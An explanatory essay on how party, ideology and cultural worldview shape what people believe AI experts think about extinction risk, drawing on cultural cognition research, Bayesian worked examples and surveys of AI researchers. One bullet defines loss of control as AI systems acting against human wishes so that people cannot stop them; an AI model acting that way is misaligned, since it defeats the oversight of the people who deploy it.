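# How Political and Group Identity Shape Beliefs About What AI Experts Think

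## What it means to perceive an expert consensus

Perceived consensus is what a person believes most experts think about a question. It can differ from what the experts do think and from the person's own view. Researchers have used the idea to explain long public disputes over climate change, nuclear waste and guns, in which people disagree about the facts and about what scientists say the facts are. Artificial intelligence raises the same difficulty, because almost nobody can work out alone whether advanced AI might end humanity. Most people therefore rely on experts, and must decide who is an expert and what most experts believe. Their party, ideology and cultural values may affect both decisions.

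In September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from the AI company Anthropic and wrote online that the people building AI believe "it could kill us all by the end of the decade". *The AI Apocalypse?* (Zeteo, 2026) reports that he had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage at which a language model learns from huge amounts of text. Suppose two people, Ruth and Walter, read his post. Ruth thinks Coxon is the right kind of expert to listen to because he has built these systems at two leading companies. Walter thinks training a model teaches a person nothing about how civilisations end, so he sees the post as just an engineer's opinion.

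Hearing from more experts does not settle the matter. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano, a well-known AI safety researcher, now sees "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control. *AI真的会毁灭人类吗？* ("Will AI Really Destroy Humanity?") (Dong, 2026) reports that Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, argued that scientists inside the labs usually notice dangers months before the public sees a model. Ruth adds two experts to her count, while Walter sees two more people from the same small world. Neither is being foolish, because building a system and predicting what it will do to the world are different skills, and no licensing board certifies the second.

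### Own view, trust, perceived consensus and policy

Ruth and Walter's quarrel mixes four things that a pollster would have to measure separately. The first is how likely or worrying they think the risk itself is. The second is how much they trust experts' knowledge and honesty, or expert credibility for short. The third is what they believe most experts think. The fourth is whether they support or oppose regulation.

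People who differ in their attitudes toward science and scientists can still see similar levels of risk in AI. For *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*, Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,519 American adults in October 2025. Almost equal shares of Democrats (48.7%) and Republicans (47.0%) chose one of the top two levels for AI's risk to society, yet the parties differed on whether scientists keep the public's interests in mind. The survey also scored people on how far they accept science as an authority. Low scorers were about as likely as high scorers to choose one of the top two risk levels (52.9% against 48.4%), but much less likely to support AI research (50.2% against 74.9%).

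What a person thinks most experts believe can differ from what that person believes. Field (2025) notes in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* that experts' estimates of the probability of an AI-caused catastrophe range from 99% (Roman Yampolskiy) to effectively zero (Yann LeCun). Either of them could describe their colleagues' opinions accurately while thinking those colleagues are wrong, and so could a layperson.

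Walter might also accept that most AI researchers are alarmed but think they are motivated by vanity or a desire for funding. He would then perceive a high consensus but have little trust in the researchers. Perceived consensus and trust do influence each other. *Learning from and about scientists* (2024), a climate experiment with 2,545 Americans, is based on the idea that telling people how many scientists agree also tells them something about what scientists are like. A researcher who wants to know which belief a message changed has to ask about both.

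Support for regulating AI can be much stronger than worry about it. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *US public perception of CAIS statement and the risk of extinction* estimated that a majority of every age group supported the statement, although the same team had estimated from an earlier survey that 66% of Americans thought extinction from AI "not at all likely". Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, also found that year that more people supported regulating AI than opposed it, but respondents reported worrying only a little about AI.

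The public has since become more worried about AI, but its trust remains low. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, and 86% wanted companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed them down. Only 24% had a lot of trust or some trust in the leaders of AI companies, several of whom have themselves warned about the risk to human survival.

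Trust also depends on who is being trusted. When the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, asked who should decide about its development, Americans put international scientific organisations, government regulators and independent scientific organisations ahead of the companies. People can also trust the same group in some respects and not others. *Public Perceptions of AI Science and Scientists Relatively More Negative* scores AI scientists separately on credibility, prudence, lack of bias, willingness to correct errors, and benefit to society. Ruth could rate them high on credibility and low on prudence.

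Of the four, perceived consensus is the most central to this subject. Climate researchers have long measured it on its own because of the gateway belief model, which holds that correcting what people think scientists agree on shifts their beliefs and worries, and then their support for action. *The Gateway Belief Model* tested that chain on 6,301 Americans and measured each link separately. For AI, *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* also treats perceived consensus as a separate step. But its messages concern beneficial uses of AI, and perceiving agreement that AI can do good is different from perceiving agreement that it might kill everyone.

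### Which group a person belongs to

Researchers measure group identity in three main ways. Party identity is the party a person feels attached to; Eom and colleagues divide their respondents into Democrats, independents and Republicans. Ideology is where people place themselves between liberal and conservative. Cultural worldview is a person's view of how society should work, which researchers score using two sets of questions. One set asks whether social roles should be ranked or equal, and the other asks how much the group may demand of the individual. Hierarchical individualists favour ranked roles and little collective interference, while egalitarian communitarians favour equality between groups and collective responsibility for welfare.

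These overlap but are not the same. A union member can vote Democratic out of family habit and be conservative on most questions. Dan Kahan, a Yale law professor who has led much of this research, doubts that many ordinary people define themselves by ideology at all. In *Politically Motivated Reasoning Paradigm*, he treats political outlooks as a stand-in for the ties that matter to people, those with the people around them, and considers cultural outlooks a better one. Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller (2025), in *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning*, are less sure that any single measure is enough. Broad identities can explain why one person takes a predictable side on guns, climate and the death penalty, but they obscure the conservatives who favour climate policy and the liberals who oppose it. Different worldviews also predict the rejection of different scientific findings.

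Whether a survey compares Americans by ideology or by party could change how divided they appear on AI. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* compares them by ideology. Between 2023 and 2026, the share who were concerned rose from 42% to 61% among liberals and went from 45% to 44% among conservatives. Eom and colleagues compared people by party and found almost no gap. The two surveys also differ in date and in the risk they name, and either difference could explain the contrasting results, so they don't establish that ideology divides Americans on AI more than party does.

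The AI debate has produced its own group identities. Safety advocates fear losing control of advanced systems and mostly want development to slow down. AI ethics critics care more about current harms, such as discrimination or the power of large companies, and some regard talk of extinction as a distraction. Accelerationists want faster progress and see caution as the greater danger. None of these identities belongs to one party; in September 2026, Dong reported that members of both parties in Congress were pushing bills to restrain AI while President Trump opposed the calls for regulation. But the labels used in the debate imply judgments about expertise. *'Godfather' of artificial intelligence warns an AI 'Chernobyl' is coming* (Kennedy, 2026) calls Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, the "Godfather of AI" and Anthropic's chief executive "Doomer Dario". Although both men are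 warning of catastrophe, the nicknames present Hinton as an authority and Anthropic's chief executive as a crank.

### Wanting a conclusion and starting from a different place

Even if Ruth and Walter belong to different parties, party may not be why they disagree. One possible explanation is motivated reasoning, which means weighing evidence to reach a desired conclusion, such as one that protects a person's standing in a group. Hutmacher and colleagues contrast this with reasoning that aims at accuracy, and add that a person can have both goals at once. Another possible explanation is that Ruth and Walter both want the truth but started with different beliefs.

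Kahan separates the two with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for changing one's mind. Write a belief as odds. Then

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio,

where the likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false. Let the claim be that most AI experts see a serious risk of extinction. Ruth starts at 60% (odds of 3 to 2) and Walter at 20% (1 to 4). They learn that several pioneers have endorsed Coxon's warning, and both judge this three times as probable if the claim is true. Ruth moves to about 82% and Walter to about 43%. They still disagree, by almost as much as before, and yet both have treated the evidence identically and moved the same way.

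Now suppose Walter's friends regard alarm about AI as the other side's hysteria. Walter dismisses the endorsements as publicity, gives them a likelihood ratio of 1, and keeps his estimate at 20%. If the same pioneers had offered reassurance, he would have found them impressive. This is motivated reasoning, because the weight he gives the evidence depends on which side its conclusion suits. Confirmation bias looks similar from outside, but in that case the weight depends on what he already believed. Kahan points out that the two can be told apart on new issues, because people with no prior belief have nothing to confirm but may still have a side.

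In practice the accounts are hard to separate, because what partisans believe usually coincides with what they would like to believe. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand, in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, argue that the standard experimental designs often cannot show that a political motive caused the result. *The Fake News Effect* (Thaler, 2020) gets around this problem by first asking each person for their median guess about some fact, the number they think the truth is equally likely to be above or below. A source of unknown honesty then says that the truth is higher or lower than that guess. Since the person considered both equally likely, neither message should change how honest they think the source is. If people trust the source more when its message suits their politics, their starting beliefs cannot be the reason. Thaler found this pattern on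 immigration, crime, climate change, gun laws and several other topics. The paper also reports that members of both parties are motivated to think their own party's members are better informed than the other's, which is close to the question of who is an expert.

Other experiments make people look more reasonable. Coulson's team gave participants arguments on social and political questions. Participants rated the arguments in line with what they already believed, as motivated reasoning would predict, but they did not polarise afterwards, and their opinions changed roughly as Bayes' rule requires. *Bayesian or biased?* reports that people who did better on a test of analytic thinking ended up closer to an unbiased Bayesian benchmark, which counts against the popular theory that clever people are just better at fooling themselves. Motive and starting belief both seem to contribute. Hutmacher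 and colleagues describe an experiment that measured the two separately and found an effect of each.

Differences in prior knowledge alone can lead people's views on AI to diverge. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) followed the audience of a talk at Harvard. Among those who knew little about the subject, 60% raised their estimate of the risk and nobody lowered it. Among self-described experts, the only changes were decreases. There were few such experts, and the audience was unusually worried to begin with. Still, the difference can be explained without party loyalty, since specialists would already know much of what was new to beginners.

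### Agreement about which risk?

"AI risk" covers too much for a question about consensus to make sense without saying more. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked experts about 24 kinds, among them weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, unemployment and the centralisation of power. For present purposes five distinctions do most of the work:

- **Extinction risk** is the possibility that advanced AI causes the end of humanity. YouGov asked in 2023 how concerned people were that AI would "cause the end of the human race on Earth".
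- **Loss of control** means that systems act against human wishes and people cannot stop them. It might lead to extinction or to something much smaller.
- **Misuse** is harm that people do with AI. Asked to choose, 52% of Quinnipiac's respondents worried more about this and 33% more about autonomous agents.
- **Economic harm** is chiefly job loss. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found Americans concerned about jobs and optimistic about scientific advances at the same time.
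- **Present harms** include discrimination, fraud and false information.

It also matters who would suffer. Eom and colleagues found that 48.6% saw high risk for society and only 24.1% for themselves.

People seem able to distinguish AI's immediate harms from its existential risks. Huber describes a study in which Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, of the University of Zurich, found that stories about existential risk do not distract the public from immediate harms. Experts' answers also depend on the question. The UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports a survey that asked more than 4,000 researchers an open question about their greatest worry, and few named extinction. Someone can think a danger is real without ranking it first. So if Ruth says that experts agree AI is dangerous and Walter says they do not, she may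 be thinking of cyberattacks and he may be thinking of extinction, and both may be right.

### What the answers would have to look like

If identity drives perceived consensus, people from different groups should give different answers about the same experts and the same named risk. The gap should remain between people who began with similar beliefs and followed similar news. That condition is hard to meet because people can sincerely infer what experts think from their own view of the risk. Walter, for example, thinks the danger is small, assumes that experts are mostly right, and infers that most of them think it is small too.

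An experiment gives a sharper test. Every participant reads about the same invented researcher, with the same degrees and employer, but is randomly assigned a version in which the researcher either warns of extinction or dismisses the risk. If identity shapes their judgments, each group will rate the researcher as more expert when the conclusion fits its own side. In the extreme case, the two groups will move further apart after reading the same new report of what experts think.

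If identity does not shape perceived consensus, groups should give about the same estimate of what experts believe, or estimates that differ only as much as their knowledge and news sources do. The invented researcher's conclusion should affect all groups equally, and a new report should move everyone the same way. A partisan gap in trust or in support for regulation would not contradict this, since identity could shape those without affecting perceived consensus. Nor does agreement on policy show that identity has no effect. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found in early 2026 that majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans all thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, but people can share that view while having quite different ideas of what experts think.

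AI raises two complications that climate change does not. First, climate scientists overwhelmingly agree that humans are warming the planet, so a researcher can mark a respondent's guess right or wrong. AI experts are divided over extinction, and the correct answer depends partly on whom one counts as an expert, which leaves more room for identity to influence whom respondents count. Second, people can only defend a group position that exists. If neither party has settled on one, equal answers from Democrats and Republicans show that identity is not dividing them yet, but their answers could still diverge once party leaders take sides. On issues that already divided people along group lines, Kahan, Jenkins-Smith and Braman (2011) reported in *Cultural Cognition of Scientific Consensus* that values shape what people believe scientists agree on.

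## How values shape who counts as an expert

The 2011 study tested cultural cognition, a theory that grew out of an older account of why people fear different dangers. In the early 1980s the anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky proposed that people tend to fear the hazards that seem to justify their preferred way of organising society. For example, someone who wants wealth and power spread evenly will readily believe that a chemical company is poisoning a river, because that would be another reason to restrain the company. But someone who values free enterprise may see the same warning as an excuse for interference and want much better evidence.

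Douglas and Wildavsky described societies along two dimensions: grid, which is how tightly rules and ranks fix what a person may do, and group, which is how far people see themselves as part of a collective. Combining the two gives four ways of life. *Navigating the Cultural Maze* (Borozdina, Tumlison and colleagues, 2024) describes the view of nature that goes with each. Egalitarians have strong groups and few ranks, and think nature is fragile. Individualists have weak groups and few ranks, and think nature recovers from most of what people do to it. Hierarchists have strong groups and many ranks, and rely on institutions and their experts to manage nature safely. Fatalists have weak groups and many ranks, and think nobody can control nature. On this account, hierarchists should be the most ready to defer to experts, but what researchers later found about climate change doesn't fit this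 prediction well.

The theory also lacked an account of how individuals come to hold the beliefs that suit their group. Åsa Boholm, a social anthropologist, complained in 1996 that it was circular, since its explanation was that people pick the risks that justify their way of life because those risks justify it. Lord (2018), in *Cultural Worldviews and Risk Perceptions*, credits Kahan and his collaborators with trying to use psychology to fill this gap. They kept the two dimensions but treated each as a continuous scale, and they replaced the fatalists with hierarchical individualists. On most contested risks, this group disagrees most with egalitarian communitarians, their opposites on both scales.

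Climate change illustrates why the two scales might have a combined effect. Hierarchical individualists have two reasons to resist the idea that the planet is in danger. As hierarchists, they would have to accept that the people in charge let it happen, and as individualists, they could expect new limits on business.

Kahan calls the motive behind this identity-protective cognition. People get friendship, standing and self-respect from the groups they belong to, and they can lose some of these by holding a belief that puts them at odds with the group. Being wrong about the climate usually does an individual no harm, because one person's opinion has no effect on the temperature.

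### How a person's list of experts becomes skewed

People form their impression of what most scientists think from the experts they have come across, taken seriously and remembered, rather than from a poll of scientists. Their values can affect each of these steps.

People's values can affect whom they trust. Lord describes what Kahan calls the cultural credibility heuristic, the tendency to trust the expertise of people who seem to share one's outlook. Kahan's team studied it in the dispute over vaccinating girls against HPV. Experts rarely announce their values, but listeners can guess them from the experts' positions on other issues. For example, someone who dislikes regulation and hears a computer scientist call for a new federal agency may see the scientist as an activist before hearing anything about AI.

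Values can also affect where a person looks for experts. Ruth will mostly hear from the experts who appear on her favourite podcasts, which she chose because she likes the hosts. This can happen without any wish to believe one thing rather than another, because supporters of different parties have different friends and experiences and so come across different information. But people can also bias their search on purpose. Someone who wants an expert to cite in an argument will stop looking after finding one who agrees.

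Values can also affect how people weigh what they find. In a 2009 experiment that Lord recounts, Kahan's team gave some participants only a definition of nanotechnology and gave others balanced information about its possible risks and benefits. Participants who saw only the definition did not divide along cultural lines. Among those who read the balanced information, egalitarian communitarians saw the most risk and hierarchical individualists the least. Kahan's team concluded that each group had credited the parts that suited it. The same could easily happen with a CV, since almost every expert has worked in a slightly different field, taken money from somebody, or not published for a while, and a reader looking for a reason to doubt the expert could use any of these.

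Memory may also skew people's beliefs about what experts think. Kahan suggests that people more easily notice and recall cases that support their side. A hierarchical individualist might remember the three occasions when a scientist on television doubted global warming and forget the thirty when a scientist did not. Such a person could judge every expert fairly at the time and still give a pollster a badly skewed estimate of how many experts doubt global warming.

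None of these routes can produce a cultural divide unless an issue already means something to the groups. In 2017 Kahan's team tried to give the Zika virus such a meaning, since few Americans had opinions about it. When the material linked the spread of Zika to immigration, hierarchical individualists rated the virus as a greater risk than egalitarian communitarians did. When it linked the spread to climate change, egalitarian communitarians gave the higher ratings. The study was about a disease, but it suggests that the public could divide over a new technology in either direction, depending on which older dispute people connect it to.

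### What the 2011 study did

Kahan and colleagues tested these ideas on about 1,500 American adults in July 2009. They scored participants on the two worldview scales, then asked them whether most expert scientists agreed with certain factual claims, disagreed, or were divided.

Among egalitarian communitarians, 78% said most experts agreed that global temperatures are rising, compared with only 19% of hierarchical individualists. Most of the other hierarchical individualists thought scientists were divided, and relatively few thought most experts disagreed. The gap was about as large for the claim that human activity is causing the warming. In the study's statistical model, egalitarian communitarians were 59.2 percentage points more likely than hierarchical individualists to say most experts agreed with that claim.

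The other two issues make it hard to believe that one group listens to scientists and the other does not. On both, hierarchical individualists were the group more likely to say that most experts agreed with the claim. One claim was that radioactive waste from nuclear power can be stored safely deep underground, and the other was that letting people carry concealed handguns reduces violent crime. Egalitarian communitarians leaned towards thinking that experts rejected the handgun claim.

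The study compared each group's answers with reports from the National Academy of Sciences, which advises the US government. The Academy supported the view that humans are causing global warming, as egalitarian communitarians tended to say. It also considered deep burial of nuclear waste sound, which was closer to the hierarchical individualists' answer. It found that the evidence could not show whether handgun laws raised or lowered crime, so the best answer was that experts were divided, but each group tended to say that experts agreed with its own side. Across the three issues, neither group's answers matched the Academy's positions better than the other's.

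A survey like this cannot rule out that people inferred what scientists think from their own view of the risk, so the study included an experiment.

Participants imagined that a friend was undecided about one of the three issues, planned to read a book on it, and wanted to know whether its author seemed a knowledgeable and trustworthy expert. They saw the author's invented CV, which listed a doctorate from one elite university, a professorship at another, and membership in the National Academy of Sciences. They also read an excerpt from the book. The researchers kept the CV the same but randomly varied whether the excerpt argued that the risk was high or that it was low or unproven.

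When the climate author said the danger was real, 88% of egalitarian communitarians agreed that the author was a trustworthy and knowledgeable expert, compared with 23% of hierarchical individualists. When the same author played down the danger, hierarchical individualists were the group more likely to see the author as an expert. Responses to the nuclear waste and handgun authors reversed in the same way, though the reversal was weakest for nuclear waste.

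This can lead two groups to opposite ideas of what scientists think. If a person meets professors of both opinions but decides each time that those who disagree with the person's own view are not real experts, that person will eventually report, sincerely, that all the real experts agree. Kahan inferred that announcing a consensus would do little to settle such disputes, although other researchers contest this.

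The findings are about climate change, nuclear waste and handguns, which people had long argued about by 2009. Most participants already had a view, which allows a less damning explanation of what they did.

### The same result from people with no bias

It can be sensible to think less of an expert who says something you have good reason to believe is false. If a doctor with an excellent CV told you that smoking was good for the lungs, you would question the doctor's judgment.

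Suppose Ruth thinks it 80% likely that some new technology is dangerous, and Walter thinks it 20% likely. They hear from an expert they know nothing about. Both start out thinking the expert is equally likely to be reliable (right 90% of the time) or uninformative (right 50% of the time). The expert says the technology is dangerous.

Ruth asks how probable that statement was on each assumption. A reliable expert would say "dangerous" 90% of the time if the technology is dangerous and 10% of the time if it is safe, so from where she stands the chance is

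0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74.

An uninformative expert would say it half the time, whatever the truth. Because she started with the two kinds of expert equally likely, her new probability that this one is reliable is

0.74 ÷ (0.74 + 0.50) ≈ 60%.

Walter does the same calculation with his own starting belief. For him, the chance that a reliable expert would say "dangerous" is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26, so he puts the chance that this expert is reliable at 0.26 ÷ (0.26 + 0.50), or about 34%. If the expert had said "safe", their ratings would have been swapped.

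| | Belief in danger at first | Expert reliable, after a warning | Expert reliable, after reassurance | Belief in danger, after a warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 80% | 60% | 34% | 90% |
| Walter | 20% | 34% | 60% | 37% |

This is the pattern from the 2011 experiment. Ruth and Walter saw the same expert with the same record but formed opposite opinions of the expert, and those opinions would have switched if the expert had taken the opposite position. Neither of them wanted a particular answer. The last column also shows that Walter listened, since his belief in the danger nearly doubled even as his opinion of the expert fell.

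The example can also produce a false consensus. If Ruth and Walter hear from ten such experts, five who warn and five who reassure, the opinions cancel out, so Ruth stays at 80% and Walter at 20%. But Ruth now gives each warner a 55% chance of being reliable and each reassurer 26%, while Walter gives each warner 26% and each reassurer 55%. If asked to count only the experts they think are probably reliable, Ruth will count the five warners and say that all of them see a danger, while Walter will count the five reassurers and say that none of them does. This fits AI better than climate change because AI experts are split over extinction.

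The 65-point gap between the two groups in Kahan's climate result can't be compared directly with the 26-point gap between Ruth and Walter. Kahan's gap is in the share of people who agreed that the author was an expert, while Ruth and Walter's is in how confident they are. If fifty people had Ruth's confidence and fifty had Walter's, the first fifty would all say that the warning expert was probably reliable and the other fifty would all say the opposite, so the gap in shares would be 100 points. We therefore can't tell from the size of a divide whether bias caused it.

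The example takes Ruth's 80% and Walter's 20% for granted. If Walter reached 20% by spending years ignoring things he didn't want to hear, his opinion is still a product of motivated reasoning, even though his reasoning about this expert is faultless. So even if people update correctly today, that would not show that identity played no part in their beliefs.

### Trying to tell the two apart

Psychologists have known about this difficulty since at least 1993, when Jonathan Koehler wrote about it. In 2019 James Druckman and Mary McGrath raised it for climate change, arguing that much of what looks like identity protection among climate sceptics could come from people who want to be accurate but disagree about which evidence and sources are credible.

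Tappin and colleagues identify a flaw in designs like Kahan's, which they call "outcome switching" because the researchers keep an expert's credentials or a study's methods the same and switch the conclusion. Blaming political motivation for the result requires assuming that switching the conclusion changes nothing else that matters to participants' reasoning, an assumption statisticians call excludability. It fails here because a new conclusion also changes how well the excerpt fits with what the participant already believed, and Ruth and Walter show that this can be enough to produce the result. Experiments that keep a policy fixed and switch the party that endorses it have the same problem, since a party's endorsement can carry real information about the policy.

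In Kahan's defense, the nanotechnology participants had hardly any prior beliefs about the technology and still divided. That is a fair point, but I doubt it is decisive. Even if they knew nothing about nanotechnology, they might have known a good deal about how companies and regulators have behaved in the past. Someone who thinks industry usually hides its dangers has a starting opinion about every new industry.

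Little and Nunnari (2025), in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, found a test that avoids the problem and still uses real political information. It relies on the fact that, under Bayes' rule, the order in which evidence arrives should not affect what a person ends up believing. With motivated reasoning, the order does matter. Ruth has a reason to dismiss the arguments against a measure if she already knows her party supports it, but if she learns of her party's support last, she has already heard those arguments with an open mind.

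In the first study, participants considered real American ballot propositions that had supporters and opponents in both parties. The researchers randomly varied which party's endorsements people saw, and whether they saw them before or after a set of reasons for and against. Many of the results resembled earlier findings. An endorsement from a person's own party moved their vote more than twice as much as a good reason did, and people found reasons more persuasive when they matched the party's position. But people voted the same way whether they learned their party's position at the start or at the end, as we would expect if they were treating the endorsement as information.

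The second study left out the parties and randomly assigned participants to argue for or against a proposition. This time, it mattered whether they learned their side before or after reading the information. Among people who learned it afterward, those arguing for the proposition were about 7% more likely to say they would vote for it than those arguing against. Among people who learned it beforehand, the difference was nearly 12%, because having a case to make changed how they read.

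These experiments were about policies, so they do not directly test whom people regard as an expert. The propositions also had support in both parties, and people may be more defensive about climate change or guns. Still, the results suggest that the motive Kahan describes is weaker in people reading about an issue than in people arguing about it. Little and Nunnari speculate that politicians and activists may be more prone to this motive than ordinary voters. If that applies to AI, people who argue about AI every day could have the most distorted views of who counts as an expert.

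The experiments provide some evidence against skewed recall, one of the routes described earlier. Participants in the first study were no better at remembering information that suited their party, and the memory effect in the second was small and could have been due to chance. However, a few minutes in an experiment are a poor substitute for years of watching the news. The experiments did not test biased search, another of those routes, because the researchers gave everyone the same information.

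*Estimating the causal effects of cognitive effort and policy information* reports a related result from two large experiments on party cues. Giving people information about a policy weakened the influence of their party's position, but getting them to think harder did not. This is roughly what one would expect if people rely on their party because they know little else about the policy.

### How well the scales measure worldviews

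All of the cultural research depends on survey questions that sort people by worldview. The psychologist Sander van der Linden argued in 2015 that the definitions behind these questions are circular. Kahan's work defines culture by the values that groups share, and sometimes defines the groups by their politics. This makes it unclear whether a hierarchical individualist is anything more than a certain kind of conservative. Lord partly answers this criticism with a survey of 1,533 people in Britain, in which worldviews broadly predicted which risks people worried about even after controlling for left-right politics.

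Critics also complain that worldviews explain very little. In one American study by Lennart Sjöberg, an older set of worldview scales explained an average of only 3.4% of the variation in how people rated risks. Kahan's scales do better, but the striking figures from his studies usually compare hierarchical individualists with egalitarian communitarians. That comparison leaves out everyone who is hierarchical and communitarian or egalitarian and individualist, and the typical disagreement between two Americans will be smaller than the one between the two groups he compares.

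The scales also work better in some countries than in others. Researchers check a scale's consistency with Cronbach's alpha, which is close to 1 when people who agree with one statement tend to agree with the rest, and many want at least 0.7. Lord reports that Kahan's hierarchy scale scored 0.88 in the United States and 0.76 in England, and the individualism scale 0.84 and 0.73. The full scales worked acceptably in Switzerland and Canada. They did not fit the answers of a Chinese sample, and in Austria a shortened version grouped hierarchy with individualism, which the theory treats as separate dimensions. Mary Douglas herself thought that Kahan's questions had an "American feel". Several of them are about race, which has not shaped rank everywhere as it has in the United States.

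Borozdina and colleagues found something similar when they compared 558 people in Arkansas with 1,374 in Seoul, using a different set of questions that measures the four original ways of life. The hierarchy questions had an alpha of 0.68 in Arkansas but only 0.36 in Seoul, where people who agreed that society suffers because people disobey authority were not much more likely to agree with the other two statements. The individualism questions were equally consistent in both places, but more individualistic people were less concerned about the environment in Arkansas and more concerned in Seoul.

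The evidence that values cause any of this also has a gap. Kahan's 2011 experiment randomly assigned the author's conclusion, but nobody can randomly assign participants' values, so some other difference between the groups, such as religion or where they get their news, might explain why they reacted differently. Lord tried to address this by changing people's worldviews. In an experiment with 594 people, some thought about their own deaths and read material meant to make them more egalitarian. Their scores on the worldview scales did not change, so the experiment could not show whether a change in worldview would affect how they saw any risk.

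Kahan's scales are therefore reasonable for surveying Americans about AI but doubtful for most of the world. If a survey in Seoul or Vienna found no link between worldview and trust in AI experts, values might not affect that trust there, or the questions might have failed to measure those values.

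## How far AI experts agree about the risks

We can check a belief about what most experts think only if we have evidence of the experts' views. Kahan's team could compare its participants' answers with reports from the National Academy of Sciences. For AI, the closest equivalent is a handful of surveys with different questions and respondents. They can show whether someone has judged expert opinion correctly, but not whether the experts are right about AI.

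### The newest surveys

The most detailed recent figures come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a standing group of forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) covers the panel's ninth round, from May and June 2026. Panel members estimated the probability that AI would directly cause a catastrophe in which more than 10% of the people alive die within five years. They did this for a slow scenario, in which AI is a capable assistant to human workers, and a rapid one, in which AI can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks by 2030.

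The median expert put the chance of such a catastrophe by 2100 at 2% with slow progress and 10% with rapid progress. Two experts who accept both figures could still disagree about the overall risk if they disagree about how likely rapid progress is. If these were the only two scenarios, an expert who thought rapid progress 90% likely would put the overall risk at 9.2%, while one who thought it 10% likely would put it at 2.8%.

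The panel thought smaller disasters were much more likely. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event killing at least 50 people or doing $100 billion of damage. Panel members disagreed about whether such events would frighten governments into acting before anything killed a tenth of humanity.

Experts' forecasts differ widely, which medians do not show. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that about half of the variation in forecasts came from disagreement between experts and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. One question was whether, by 2040, AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a set of famous mathematical problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a quarter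 of the experts put the chance at 81% or more and another quarter at 30% or less.

Other recent surveys asked researchers how fast AI should be developed. Tech Brew (2025) reported that four in ten AI researchers opposed developing AI as quickly as possible, while 29% were in favour. Sandle (2026) reported in November that more than half of the researchers in a new survey wanted to slow or stop development of the most advanced systems. Support for slowing down may have grown between the two surveys, but they asked different questions. A researcher can also want a slowdown because of job losses or cyberattacks without expecting extinction.

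Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers from companies and universities in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. They worried most often about the concentration of power and about progress speeding up out of public view. They disagreed about when this automation might happen and how to govern it.

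### The 2023 survey of AI researchers

Quoted figures for what AI researchers think about extinction usually come from a survey that is now three years old. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) put the same question to 241 language models and still used that survey as the human benchmark in November 2026.

For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues collected predictions in October 2023 from 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. One question asked for the probability that future advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that the 1,321 people who answered this version of the question gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean is more than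 three times the median because some researchers gave very high numbers.

The median answer to other versions of the question was 5% or 10%. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) reports that between 37.8% and 51.4% of researchers, depending on the version, gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction.

These answers can support headlines that sound contradictory. Most of the researchers thought extinction or permanent disempowerment unlikely, but most also gave it at least a 5% chance. If Walter says experts don't expect AI to destroy humanity and Ruth says experts see a serious risk of it, the survey supports both claims, and neither person could fairly call the other misinformed.

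The LEAP figures can't show whether opinion has changed since 2023, because the two questions cover different outcomes. Permanent disempowerment would count in the 2023 question but might not count in LEAP's, since it need not kill anybody. A disaster that killed a fifth of humanity would count in LEAP's question even if the survivors recovered, but in that case it would not count in the 2023 one.

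Critics have long suspected that worried researchers were keener to take part. AI Impacts, which ran the survey, defends it in its *FAQ*. The team wrote to about 20,000 researchers and 15% took part. The invitation described the topic as the future of AI progress and did not mention risk. About 95% of those who started reached the end, so few can have quit over a question about extinction. The best evidence against the critics' suspicion is that the median was also 5% among researchers who had given little or no thought to the social impact of smarter-than-human machines. They probably did not take part to raise the alarm.

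That makes a large bias towards worry unlikely, although 85% of the researchers did not answer. It also does not show whether people who have barely thought about a question can have an expert opinion on it.

Answers also depend heavily on wording. When the 2023 survey asked about the full automation of labour instead of machines that could do most human jobs as well as a typical person, the median date was more than 69 years later. Opinion can change quickly too. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the median date for human-level machine intelligence moved up from 2060 to 2047. AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024 but was still preparing the results in October 2025.

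### Who counts as an expert

The Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025) compares 1,013 American experts with 5,410 members of the public, both surveyed in 2024. Pew drew its experts from authors and presenters at 21 conferences on subjects ranging from technical research to business, policy and ethics. It did not weight their answers, because nobody knows the makeup of the AI expert population.

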